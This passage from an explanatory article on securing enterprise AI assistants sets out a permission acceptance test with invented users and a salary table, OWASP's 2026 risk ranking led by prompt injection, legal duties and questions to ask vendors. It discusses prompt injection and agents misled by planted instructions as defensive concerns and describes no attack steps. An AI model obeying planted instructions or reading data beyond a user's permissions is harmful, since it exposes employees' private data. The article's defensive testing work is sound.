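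Microsoft fixed all four by October, which Datadog confirmed. When Datadog tested again in November, two had stopped appearing reliably. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog sells monitoring software and so benefits from doubts about Microsoft's logs, but customers can easily repeat its test by making a harmless change, waiting a day for slow records to arrive, and looking for the entry.

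### An acceptance test

A customer can test permissions in much the same way before employees start using the assistant. The test needs only two ordinary test accounts and some invented data, with no hostile instructions. Administrator accounts won't work because they may be able to read everything.

1. **Create two users.** One has Ana's northern rights, and the other has the equivalent southern rights.
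2. **Add marked documents.** Each has an invented project name and an invented number, so the model can't know the answer from its training. One document is for the northern user, one for the southern user and one for both. Another is open to both but has a label that should keep its contents out of the assistant's answers.
3. **Ask both users' questions.** Some should use the project's exact name, and others should describe it in different words. The permitted user has to get the right answer, because otherwise a broken index that finds nothing would pass.
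4. **Check the queries.** The company gives the assistant the invented five-row salary table and asks for the average salary. A tester then compares the tables and columns in each generated query with the user's permissions, and runs the same query by hand under that user's login.
5. **Withdraw a permission.** The tester removes the northern user from the shared document, notes the time, and asks about it in a new conversation after 15 minutes, one hour, four hours and a day.
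6. **Read the logs the next day.** Every test question should be there.

| Check | Northern user | Southern user |
|---|---|---|
| Northern document | Correct answer and source | No contents, title or hint that it exists |
| Southern document | No contents, title or hint that it exists | Correct answer and source |
| Labelled document | No contents | No contents |
| Average salary | 50,000, described as northern | 62,500, described as southern |
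| Shared document after the withdrawal | No contents once the agreed delay has passed | Correct answer and source |
| Log | Right user, agent, sources and query | Right user, agent, sources and query |

If both users ask the salary question and get 55,000, the average of all five rows, the assistant is probably using a service account that can read the whole table. A query with no condition on region isn't a failure by itself, because row-level security may add one. If the assistant queries a forbidden column and the database rejects the query, the access control worked, but the tester should still report the attempt.

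Before it runs the test, the company has to decide how long the withdrawal of access may take. It should test removing a user from a group separately from removing them from a document's own access list, because an index may update the two at different speeds. It should also check old conversations, which may still contain the document's text, and Copilot's *memories*, the facts it saves about a user. As davidrobbins notes, deleting a conversation doesn't delete a memory drawn from it, and the company's retention rules don't cover memories.

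This test is good at finding faults that happen every time, such as the wrong login or a missing label rule, but much worse at finding rare ones. If an assistant leaked on 1% of forbidden questions, a test with 60 independent questions would miss the leak about 55% of the time.

The test also doesn't check whether the assistant follows planted instructions, which takes specialist testers. A clean result can go out of date, as Datadog's did within weeks. The company should keep the test accounts and documents, automate the questions if it can, and repeat the test after changes to the assistant or its permissions.

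### Advice and legal duties

The best-known public guidance comes from OWASP, an open community of security specialists, which published its current list of the ten main risks for language model applications in August (OWASP, 2026). According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the top three are, in order, prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and *excessive agency*, meaning too much freedom to act.

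OWASP based three-quarters of the ranking on a vote by practitioners and one-quarter on public vulnerability records. It found 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On those records alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because companies defend against it heavily, so fewer successful attacks get recorded. Another possible reason is that the records leave out flaws that vendors fix without a CVE number, like the one Korman found.

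Vector and embedding weaknesses now rank ninth on OWASP's list, down from eighth in 2025, and Invicti reports that the entry's scope hasn't changed. The 2025 entry, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, recommends an index that respects permissions, strict separation between groups, classification of the stored data and retrieval logs that nobody can alter. It also recommends accepting data only from trusted and verified sources. A company can follow that last recommendation for a folder of HR policies, but not for an assistant that reads email from strangers.

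For such an assistant, the 2026 list has more useful advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." It recommends building the surrounding system so that a misled model can't do serious damage. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise expects the risk of prompt injection to remain. OWASP (2026) has taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help companies enforce limits while an agent is running.

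Ana's company can ignore all of this advice unless a contract or regulator requires it. Legal duties usually depend on the type of data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to protect personal data, including salaries, with security appropriate to the risk, whether a person or an assistant reads it. A vendor that processes such data for a customer must also give the customer the information needed to show compliance, and allow audits. In the United States, health-care organisations have to meet the security rules of a law called HIPAA. Pistachio points out that some may rely on Microsoft's audit log to do so, which makes an undisclosed gap in the log also a legal problem.

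### What to ask the vendor

A large customer may be able to negotiate its contract, while a small one may have to accept standard terms. Either can ask questions before buying and leave a feature off if the answers are poor.

The vendor's most useful promise would be to notify the customer of any flaw that exposed its data or left gaps in its logs, whatever the severity rating and whether or not the customer has to act. The notice should give the dates affected and arrive while the customer still has its records. Ana's company could also ask for the guardrails' detection and false-alarm rates, measured against attackers who adapt.

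Independent tests are worth asking about, though customers may not see the results. Snowflake (2026) has arranged for PromptArmor to test some features before release and report privately. The two companies plan to publish "appropriate lessons", so they will decide what customers learn. A customer could ask for a summary of serious findings and confirmation that Snowflake has fixed them.

The company should also check whether the controls it relies on are finished. Snowflake's *Defending Your Enterprise at the Speed of AI* (June 2026) listed agent identity as in public preview. Policies to stop agents from moving data outside Snowflake and a tool to detect unusual transfers were only in private preview, so most customers couldn't use them yet.

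Finally, Ana's company should ask who pays if the assistant leaks data. In its published answers on AI, Snowflake promises to defend customers who have accepted its AI terms against intellectual property claims over the output of finished features. It makes no similar promise there about leaked salaries, so the company would have to look for one in the main contract.
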